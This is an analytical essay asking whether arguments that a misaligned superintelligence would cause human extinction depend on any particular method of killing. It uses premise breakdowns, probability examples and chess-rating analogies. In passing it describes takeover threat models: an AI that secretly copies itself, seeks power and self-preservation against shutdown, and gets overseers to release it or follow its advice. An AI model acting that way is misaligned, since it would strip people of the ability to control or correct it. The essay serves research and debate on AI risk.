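# Whether the extinction conclusion of AI takeover arguments depends on a specific method of killing

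## The takeover argument and its last step

Some researchers argue that if people build AI systems far more capable than themselves, those systems will probably take control of the world, and every human will then die. The argument dates back to at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a version of it in his book *Superintelligence*. People who hear it often ask exactly how the AI would kill us.

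In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on training models, as he had earlier at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both added that existing models pose no threat of extinction.

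Journalists asked how AI would kill everyone. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, described two broad paths, in which people either turn a very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. CNN, in a wire story that Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people. It considered an engineered disease, self-replicating robots and nuclear weapons, and found difficulties with each. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with present-day capabilities. That may well be right, but Coxon and Hubinger had said much the same, and they fear a kind of system that does not exist yet.

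In the CNA commentary *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, sorts the usual answers into five. He orders them from vaguest to most precise, which he thinks is also the order from least to most probable. The vaguest is "we'll never know", because a human can no more imagine what a superintelligence would do than a dog can imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh calls this a catch-22. By this answer he presumably means a method that no one has thought of. If he meant only that some method would work, the answer could not be less probable than an engineered disease working, because a disease that worked would make it true.

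### Terms

The September coverage mixed several outcomes. Axios pointed out that some people who give odds of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction" or something similarly bad, in a post that appears in LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) had already used the word loosely. It calls one school of thought the "extinction doctrine" because its members predict extinction most often, although some of their scenarios leave the human species alive. This does little harm in casual talk, but it matters for a question about methods, because an AI system could take control of human affairs without being able to kill everybody.

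*Superintelligence* means an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

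A system is *misaligned* if its goals differ in important ways from those its developers intended. Talk of goals need not imply an inner life. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would lead to the death of everyone on Earth. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they use "want" in the mundane sense in which a chess program wants to win, in that it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

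*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control over the world's future against the will of humans, whether or not anyone dies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat it this way in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they warn that systems with the wrong goals may prefer a world they fully control. *Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, though they may still be alive. Sienicki and Sienicki note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that disempowered humans might even be prosperous.

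*Extinction* means the death of every human being. A catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would still leave about 83 million alive. Sienicki and Sienicki even distinguish extinction from a state in which the survivors can no longer have children, because concluding that extinction would follow requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

### The argument in six premises

Writers differ in how many steps they make explicit. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a version with only two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Nearly everything that bears on methods of killing is packed into the second. Unpacked, the argument looks like this:

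1. Humans build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals are misaligned.
3. It seeks control over the world's future.
4. It succeeds.
5. It has reason to kill humans, or to do things that kill them.
6. It has at least one workable way to kill all of them.

If all six premises hold and the system acts on its reasons, humans go extinct. Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so a reader who thinks premise 1 is far-fetched may still find premise 6 easy to accept, since it is about a system that is already superintelligent, misaligned and in control.

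Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 2 by pointing to how companies make AI systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and no engineer can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Premise 3 relies on the idea of an instrumental goal, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes as a stepping stone to the system's final aim. Control over resources helps with many aims, so a system might seek it without valuing it for its own sake. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes this incentive to seek power over humans central to the case for concern.

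Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about premise 4. They compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern military. Kraus is less sure, because intelligence is not the same as power. Laboratories could tighten their security, and billions of other capable AI agents might stand in a superintelligence's way. Walsh makes a similar point about Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. He writes that the factories would need planning permission and that activists would block the bulldozers. That is a fair reply to a system that acts openly and obeys the law, but the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story steals a copy of itself and works in secret.

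Premise 5 covers two situations. In one, the system kills people deliberately, perhaps because they might switch it off. In the other, people die as a side effect of its plans for the planet. Soares described the second to CNN, saying that AI systems that have a use for more computers and do not care about people "just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". Neither situation follows automatically from a desire for power. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues grant that AI systems might want power to some extent without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction, and they offer nation-states as an example.

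People who make the argument often leave premise 6 unstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, reconstructs one pessimistic chain from 14 instances by 12 speakers. The chain starts with vastly capable systems whose goals do not fit human welfare, moves to self-preservation and resource acquisition, adds that most possible goals have no place for humans, and concludes with "extinction or catastrophic harm". It includes no method of killing, but it still depends on premise 6, because a system with reason to kill humanity but no means of doing so would not cause extinction.

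### How far Katja Grace's version goes

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has written one of the more careful statements of the case. She outlined it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) so that she could raise a long list of objections to it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of something comparably final.) In 2024 she set it out more formally with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a page on the AI Impacts wiki.

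The formal version assumes that people will at some point develop "superhuman AI" and that nobody will take special action to reduce the danger. "Superhuman AI" means systems that match or beat every human at nearly everything and are well ahead at some things. The argument then proceeds in three steps.

- Some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, in the sense that they systematically choose actions which make some states of the world more probable than others.
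- The outcomes that such systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
- If most superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will either get what they want or at least wrest control from humans and produce a future that nobody wants.

Grace concludes that superhuman AI is likely, by default, to bring about an "extinction-level bad" future. Extinction here is a measure of badness, so a future in which humans survive with no say over anything would satisfy the conclusion if it were bad enough. Her 2022 version measures badness against an empty universe. The shortest version, from the talk slides in *Will AI end everything?*, goes from very smart AI with bad goals to the conclusion only that the "future is bad".

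Grace supports her third step with two possibilities, only one of which needs to be true. In the fast one, a superhuman system rapidly destroys humanity because humans oppose its goals and so threaten them. In the slow one, AI systems accumulate power and resources until they control the future, which does not require anyone to die. Her argument therefore covers roughly premises 1 to 4, and reaches premises 5 and 6 only in the fast case, where she mentions "very powerful technologies" and "very sophisticated strategies" without specifying which ones.

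Grace also doubts the fast branch. No entity has ever rapidly destroyed the world, so it seems unlikely on its face that one would. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant scientist. She therefore sees no reason to expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to make better weapons than a whole society can.

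Grace's objection depends heavily on the word "somewhat". In that 2022 discussion she has in mind systems a little beyond the most capable human, while a superintelligence in the sense of premise 1 is far beyond that. She accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over the world. Her objection is therefore strong against a takeover by AI with an early, modest lead over humans, but rather weak against premise 6 as it stands. She concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

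### Premise 6 and its neighbours

Whether the extinction conclusion depends on a specific method of killing is a question about premise 6 and how it relates to premises 4 and 5.

How much premise 4 depends on the method of killing differs between Grace's two branches. On the fast branch, the AI system takes over by killing people. The method then has to work against people who still have armies, hospitals and access to the power supply, and if it fails, the takeover may fail too. On the slow branch, the system is already in control when the killing starts. It can wait and try something else if one method fails, and a method that would have been hopeless against organised resistance might be good enough.

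Premise 5 changes what counts as a method. If people die because the system has put the planet to other uses, the method is whatever industry the system runs, and it needs no weapon. Killing everyone on purpose is harder to complete, because the system must have enough reason to pursue the last survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that these survivors are a problem for the argument because people live far apart and in different circumstances, and some may adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. An argument for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

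Soares and those who agree with him hold that any named method of killing is only an example. They argue that a superintelligence would come up with methods humans can't imagine, so a flaw in one example barely weakens the conclusion, much as we can expect the stronger chess player to win even if we don't know which moves they will play.

Their critics answer that the argument then relies heavily on methods nobody has tested. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence was "handwaving", and that policy needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Vermeer had argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that killing everyone would not be so easy.

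AI 2027, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project, made the question concrete for many readers because in one of its endings AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon.

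## What it means for the conclusion to depend on a method

Suppose virologists showed that no biological weapon could do what the one in AI 2027 does. Some readers would think this refuted the whole argument, and others would reply that the AI would use something else. They would disagree partly because "depends on" can mean at least three things.

### Logical, evidential and persuasive dependence

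An argument depends *logically* on a method if its conclusion doesn't follow without that method. The six-premise argument doesn't depend on any particular method in this way. Premise 6 (the *method premise*) requires only that some method would work, so showing that a particular engineered disease would fail doesn't refute it.

Some versions of the argument depend logically on a method. If someone's only reason for concluding that everyone will die is that an AI will release a disease lethal enough to kill us all, then evidence that the disease would leave survivors removes their support for the conclusion.

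A conclusion can easily be logically independent of any particular method, but that doesn't make it true. Showing that a particular plan for robbing a bank would fail doesn't refute the claim that somebody will find a way to rob it, yet that claim may still be false.

An argument depends *evidentially* on a method to the extent that our confidence in the conclusion should fall when we learn that the method doesn't work. A method is *illustrative* if its failure would leave the conclusion about as probable as before, and *essential* if its failure would remove most of the support for the conclusion. Many methods will fall in between.

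How much a particular method matters to the conclusion depends on why someone believes that some method would work. Someone who went through a list of methods and found only one that looked workable should mostly give up that belief if the method fails. The belief depends much less on any one example if it rests on the view that a much more capable opponent usually finds a way to win.

The conclusion depends *persuasively* on a method if people believe the conclusion because of a vivid example of that method. This can differ from evidential dependence, because an example can raise or lower a reader's confidence more than the evidence warrants. A story about a disease might convince a reader who was unmoved by the abstract argument, even though the story adds very little evidence. Another reader might notice a scientific mistake in the story and reject the whole argument, even though other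 methods remain. When journalists ask how exactly AI would kill us, they may want evidence for the method premise, or they may just want something they can picture.

### A worked example

To illustrate evidential dependence with invented numbers, suppose a superintelligence could try five methods, each with a 20% chance of working. The methods are independent, so learning whether one works doesn't change the probability that the others do.

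1. Each method has an 80% chance of failing.
2. The chance that all five fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%.
3. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 67%.

Now suppose we learn that one of the five methods doesn't work. The chance that the other four all fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one works is about 59%. Ruling out a fifth of the methods lowered that chance by only eight percentage points, so the method we ruled out was mostly an example.

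Next, suppose there is a 50% chance of a shared obstacle, meaning some feature of the world that would defeat all five methods. If there is no such obstacle, each method independently has a 40% chance of working. Each method's overall chance is still 20% (half of 40%), so a person who assessed the methods one at a time would notice no difference from the first case.

1. If there is no obstacle, the chance that all five fail is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8%. At least one then works with probability 92%.
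2. If there is an obstacle, none of them works.
3. Each situation has a 50% chance, so at least one method works with probability 0.5 × 0.92, or 46%.

If we learn that one method fails, there is one fewer method, and we also have some evidence that the obstacle exists.

1. The method could have failed because of the obstacle, which had a 50% chance. It could also have failed with no obstacle present, which had a chance of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The total chance of failure was 80%.
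2. Given the failure, the chance that the obstacle exists is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The chance that it doesn't is 37.5%.
3. If there is no obstacle, at least one of the remaining four methods works with probability 87%.
4. The chance that some method works is now 0.375 × 0.87, or 33%.

The same failure that lowered the chance by eight percentage points in the first case lowers it by thirteen here, from a lower starting point. The second case's chance also shrinks relative to the first's with every failure, from about two thirds of it at the start to about a quarter at the end.

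| Methods known to fail | Chance that another works, if independent | Chance that another works, with a possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 46% |
| 1 | 59% | 33% |
| 2 | 49% | 21% |
| 3 | 36% | 11% |
| 4 | 20% | 5% |

People who make the takeover argument will say that five methods are far too few, because a superintelligence would think of many more. With twenty independent methods that each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works rises to 99%. But if the shared obstacle would defeat all twenty, that chance can't exceed 50%, however many methods are added. So "it would think of something else" is a good answer to a problem with one method but a much weaker one when every method has the same problem.

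It also matters why a method fails. Suppose we learn that a disease wouldn't work because of a quirk of the human immune system that doesn't affect the other methods. This is no evidence of a shared obstacle, so the probability of one stays at 50%, and the chance that at least one of the other four methods works is 0.5 × 0.87, or 44%, only two or three points lower than before. If we learn instead that the disease would fail because of the shared obstacle, the chance drops to zero. A critic who wants to weaken the extinction conclusion should therefore look for objections that apply to multiple methods.

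### Obstacles that several methods might share

One candidate is the slowness of physical experiments. A superintelligence might think thousands of times faster than a person, but that wouldn't make cells divide faster, and a new machine could still break in ways its designer didn't foresee. Any method that relies on new technology probably requires some testing. Better reasoning should reduce the number of tests, though nobody knows by how much.

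Another obstacle is that AI systems depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. Until robots can do that work, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, whichever method it used. An AI that understood this would have a reason to wait, so the obstacle affects whether it would want to kill everyone as well as whether it could.

Early detection is a third obstacle. Large preparations leave traces, and people who notice them in time might shut down the computers involved before any method of killing is ready.

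None of these obstacles would block every method equally. Nuclear weapons already exist, so slow experiments would do little to stop an AI from using them. Spreading a disease presumably takes less labor than building an army of robots. The methods are therefore probably neither fully independent of each other nor all blocked by a single obstacle.

These obstacles also matter much more on the fast branch of Grace's argument than on the slow one, because on the slow branch the system has time to run experiments and build a robotic workforce. People might then detect its plans but be unable to do anything about them.

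Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, gives reasons to doubt that detection would help even earlier than that, because people who know about the AI may give it power anyway. An AI that wants to break free may struggle to get the resources for a takeover while its creators are supervising it or while it is on the run from them. But its creators might release it voluntarily, perhaps to keep up with competitors or because they trust it. They might also keep it confined as an adviser and then follow its advice every time, since it has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by overruling it.

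### Many routes or many steps

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of modelling a disaster. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if all of several conditions hold, so it can't be more probable than the least probable condition. The entry's example is Carlsmith's model, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition.

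The six-premise argument is also conjunctive, but its method premise contains a disjunction, because any workable method would make it true. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by AI Impacts, has a similar mixed structure, describing several routes to disaster and breaking them into steps.

Because of this mixture, adding methods to the list can't raise the chance of extinction by this route above the chance that the other premises are all true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first five premises have a 30% chance of all being true. If the method premise then has a 67% chance of being true, the chance of extinction is about 20%. Ruling out one independent method lowers it to about 18%. Even if the method premise were certain, the figure would be only 30%. A sixth method gives someone who doubts that a superintelligence would be misaligned no reason to change their mind.

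Soares gave the best-known defence of the disjunctive view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argues that humanity survives only if several things all go right, replying to people who told him that the catastrophe he expected seemed to require a narrow set of events. He thinks the state of the world has to allow someone to deploy AI safely, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations building the systems have to make good decisions under pressure. Each of these breaks down into further requirements. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

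If survival requires A and B and C, then ruin follows from the failure of A or B or C. The same situation can look conjunctive or disjunctive depending on which outcome we describe. Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe, and Soares lists what has to happen for survival. Neither form is wrong in itself, but Carlsmith and Soares can still disagree about which items on the lists are necessary.

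Soares's list covers how people might come to build a misaligned superintelligence and fail to stop it, which falls mostly under premises 1 and 2 of the argument above. It contains no methods of killing. One commenter, titotal, complained that Soares took it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied with a single general claim about capability, that human intelligence is easy to beat. His reasons included that evolution never selected the human brain for doing science and that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. When Soares calls ruin disjunctive, he doesn't mean that there are many independent ways to kill everyone, so his post isn't evidence for that claim.

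*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the word in yet another way, applying it to the hypothesis that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. Such an AI might be faster than people or better at mathematics, and the post argues that many such advantages would each be enough to outperform them. This supports premise 4 and gives some indirect support to the method premise, since an AI with any of these advantages would presumably be better at finding methods.

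Sotala's argument comes closer to relying on any one of several methods. He observes that most discussion of AI risk centers on one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. He thinks critics are right that this story requires many specific details, so he sets out many paths, any of which could have bad consequences. An AI might do major damage through social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare or "something else". It could be dangerous without being superintelligent in every respect.

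But Sotala's paths lead to different outcomes. In his "wars of the desperate AIs", many AI systems attack early for fear that a rival will act first, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. His threshold for a catastrophe is ten million deaths. Even in his "classic takeover", the AI eliminates humanity "as a dominant player on Earth", which some humans might survive. All these paths add to the probability of catastrophe, but only some add to the probability of extinction, and a disjunction supports a conclusion only if every branch leads to it.

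### The multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse

Yudkowsky argues that people who break a prediction into many steps often end up with a probability that is far too low, and he calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his diagnosis and replies to it. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters make three mistakes:

- They don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. If Trump had already got through the early stages, Silver's original picture of the race would have been wrong, and he should have raised his estimates for the rest.
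- They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. Six stages at 50% each come to less than 2%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether people frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replies that he did assume the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he considered other routes to revival and found them very unlikely. He also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people will get through each stage of a sale, and he says it does much better there than guessing the total directly. He adds that two failures are too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

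Kaufman seems right that multiplying probabilities is fine if each one takes account of the steps before it. Yudkowsky's second point is the important one for the method premise. A critic might reason that an AI would have to design a disease, produce it in secret and spread it everywhere, and that the disease would then have to kill even the most isolated people. If the product of these probabilities is tiny, the critic has a good argument that extinction by that disease is unlikely. To argue against the method premise, the critic would have to do the same for the alternatives or find an obstacle that they share.

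Others have turned the charge of multiple-stage fallacy against people who predict doom. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and a more hopeful character, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI systems become stronger than humans, and that people can't get all of them right on the first critical try. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance of success is 90%. If we split it into 24 supposedly independent parts and give each a cautious 95%, the product is 29%. To get back to 90%, we would have to give each part about 99.6%. She compares Doomimir's argument to saying that nobody could build an image generator because it would have to get hands, birds and pleasing colours right. People did build image generators, and those problems weren't independent.

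A commenter on the dialogue makes much the same point as Kaufman, that the multiplication is valid and the mistake is to treat optional stages as required or fail to update on the earlier stages.

Soares anticipates this objection. He accepts that his requirements for survival are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He thinks they all depend on humanity's general competence, which he rates very low, citing the US government's response to COVID. He says he would be less confident if he learned that humanity was about to become much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. One hidden fact could therefore undermine most of the reasons for expecting ruin, just as the shared obstacle in the worked example could defeat every method of killing.

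The fallacy also has a reverse form. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a writer who posts as TFD argues that anyone can make an event look likely by listing many ways for it to happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. TFD notes that people rarely do the calculation explicitly and instead just call the case "disjunctive", which hides the overestimate.

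If each of the five methods has a 5% chance of working instead of 20%, and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 23% instead of 67%. Few people could say confidently whether an untested method has a 5% or a 20% chance of killing everyone. Adding the probabilities would be even worse, since five methods at 20% would come to 100%. Adding is correct only when no two of the possibilities can both be true, and two methods of killing could both be workable.

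Extra routes to extinction support the conclusion most when the reasons for believing in them are different. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) says that his account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh draw on different evidence, and he thinks this makes the case for taking the whole family of such accounts seriously more robust. Five methods of killing would add much less of this kind of support if they all rested on the same guess about how quickly an AI could invent new technology.

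### How details and lists affect belief

A story about a specific method is always less probable than the bare claim that some method would work, but people may well find it more believable. Yudkowsky (2007) warned about this tendency in *Burdensome Details*. He describes a 1981 experiment in which 68% of subjects ranked President Reagan as more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. This can't be right, because whenever he does both, he supports unwed mothers. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. According to a later summary of the essay, Yudkowsky's advice is to feel each added detail driving the probability of a claim down towards zero.

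Yudkowsky attributes the mistake to people judging how representative a story sounds instead of how probable it is, and he thinks the experiments settled the matter. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* disputes this. The effect is well documented, but the paper calls it remarkable that no explanation is generally accepted. One rival explanation is that subjects understand the wording differently from the experimenters.

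The warning applies both to people who write scenarios and to people who criticise them. Writers should expect their details to make readers too confident, and critics should remember that a detailed scenario can be unlikely even when the general claim is likely, because the general claim covers every method, including those nobody has described.

Listing the ways an event could happen can make it seem more probable. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people generally judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" to be more probable than "death from an accident", though both cover exactly the same deaths. They call this kind of listing *unpacking*.

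Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more probable when more of them are listed separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", while the other half were given three additional diagnoses. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three additional diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%.

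In another of their experiments, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. *Medicine in words and numbers* later found the same pattern with other medical cases, whether people answered in words or in numbers. The excess also tends to grow with the number of possibilities, according to research that *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reviews.

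Readers will therefore probably give extinction a higher probability after reading a list of five methods than after reading that an AI would find some way. This doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the underlying error to a tendency to discount possibilities that nobody has specified. On that reading, people who hear only the abstract argument underestimate the risk, and the list corrects their estimate. In the heart attack experiment, however, every group overestimated its outcome compared with the rates in the medical literature, so the explicit descriptions made the estimates less accurate. There are no comparable records for checking estimates of human extinction.

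Lists can also lower readers' estimates. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that when people learn several pathways to an outcome together with the probability of each, they judge the outcome less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* traced this at least partly to a small share of participants who gave very low answers, and found that the effect shrank when people got help understanding the numbers. So a writer who lists five methods might raise readers' estimates, but adding "20%" after each might lower some of them, since not everyone will work out that the combined probability is 67%.

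Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. People usually name the methods of killing and tell stories about them, but describe the alternative only as the AI failing. Tversky and Koehler's theory predicts that people would judge extinction less probable if the alternative were also split into specific cases, such as the AI's tests taking too long, people catching it early, or some people surviving.

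## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument that doesn't require them to list methods of killing and defend each one. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how, because the grandmaster picks moves that lead to a win. In the same way, they argue, people could be confident that a superintelligence would get what it wanted without knowing what it would do. If they are right, the fact that nobody can describe a workable way to kill everyone is a weak objection. If only a superintelligence could find such a method, people would fail to describe it whether or not it existed.

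### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into this problem when he wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. He later recalled the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The online explainer *What is Vinge's principle?* gives the resulting rule, known as Vinge's Law, that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. An author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too. An author can still write that the genius wins, but it is hard to write the genius's plan.

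*Vinge's principle* applies the same idea to real agents. According to the entry *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, an agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Suppose a club player could name Deep Blue's move in every position. She could then play those moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue. But Kasparov would easily beat her, so there must be positions in which she can't name the move. For the same reason, Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves, gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it that good.

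A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations with pen and paper. That's true in principle, but it doesn't refute the argument, because someone who did this would play as well as Deep Blue, only far more slowly.

Vinge's principle doesn't hold in simple domains. Most adults can learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so no amount of intelligence will produce a move that surprises and beats them. The principle also only rules out predicting *every* move. The club player will often guess right, for instance when Deep Blue has an obvious chance to take her queen, and she can still lose badly because of the few moves she gets wrong. So the principle gives people a reason not to rely on a guess about a superintelligence's method, but it doesn't show that every such guess must be wrong.

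### What a belief about skill predicts

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it could mean to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could see. He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. If Kasparov plays Mr. G, Yudkowsky puts more probability on final positions where Kasparov has won, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would be evidence against his belief.

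His other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows enough about the city.

People usually predict the outcome of a process by working through the steps that lead to it, as astronomers do with the planets. In these two cases, we predict the outcome without knowing the steps. Yudkowsky and others came to call this *Vingean uncertainty*. As Arbital describes it, when we become more convinced that a chess program is strong, we become more confident that it will win but less confident about its next move.

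This is a stronger claim than "we'll never know", the answer Walsh found vaguest, because it implies that the winner gets easier to predict even as a superintelligence's moves get harder to predict.

### How strong a prediction chess ratings allow

Chess players can put numbers on this. The Elo rating system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number based on results against other rated players. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score in a game between them is

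E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. Suppose A is rated 2400 and B is rated 2000.

1. Rb − Ra is −400, and dividing by 400 gives −1.
2. 10 to the power of −1 is 0.1.
3. E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

If A were rated 2800 instead, the exponent would be −2 and E would be 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 0.91 isn't necessarily a 91% chance of winning. Over a hundred games, it could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses.

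The formula doesn't refer to moves, openings or styles of play, so a person who had never seen a chessboard could use it to forecast results. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a self-satisfied amateur called Mr. Humman thinks such forecasting must be a mistake, because nobody has a number in their head that determines how well they play. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400, which would require a rating of about 2330, and he loses. Another character, Tessa, explains that ratings work without any such number because results are mostly transitive. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third.

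Mr. Humman also says that anyone truly better than him would have to produce "some sort of miracle move" that he didn't know was possible. He can't think of one, so he concludes that nobody is better. Yudkowsky presumably means him to represent people who won't take superintelligence seriously until someone names the weapon it would use. The story is unkind to such people, and several readers complained that Humman is a caricature, but the mistake is real. A weak player's failure to imagine a better move is stronger evidence of his limited skill than of there being no better move.

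Comparisons between people and machines are rougher. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best engines above 3600. For the engine Stockfish, the blogger titotal estimates 3549 for version 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, TechSpot gives about 3653 for a modern version, and *Generalisation isn't actually that important* gives 3700. Against Carlsen at his peak, the lowest Stockfish rating gives the engine an expected score of about 0.98, and the highest about 0.99.

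Those last two figures are less reliable than they look, because humans get their ratings mainly by playing other humans, and engines mainly by playing other engines. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone in one pool would not change its predictions for games within that pool. Subtracting a human's rating from an engine's therefore assumes that the two scales line up, and there are few games between humans and engines to check this.

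Odds calculated from ratings are less reliable when the gap between players is very large, even within one pool. titotal calculates a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but calls such estimates somewhat crude and suspects the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. With a gap that large, most of the remaining uncertainty is about things the rating doesn't measure.

None of this casts doubt on who would win. But chess can provide at most a probability for a particular kind of contest, based on a record of similar contests.

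### An opponent who is unpredictable and bad

Yudkowsky wrote *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) partly to keep readers from concluding that unpredictable opponents are dangerous. He imagines a computer that plays chess using his own guesses about Kasparov. In each position, he estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each move, and the computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. Readers of the essay call the machine RYK, for Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov.

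Yudkowsky's forecast for the next move is the same whether he faces Kasparov or RYK, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and has a decent chance against RYK.

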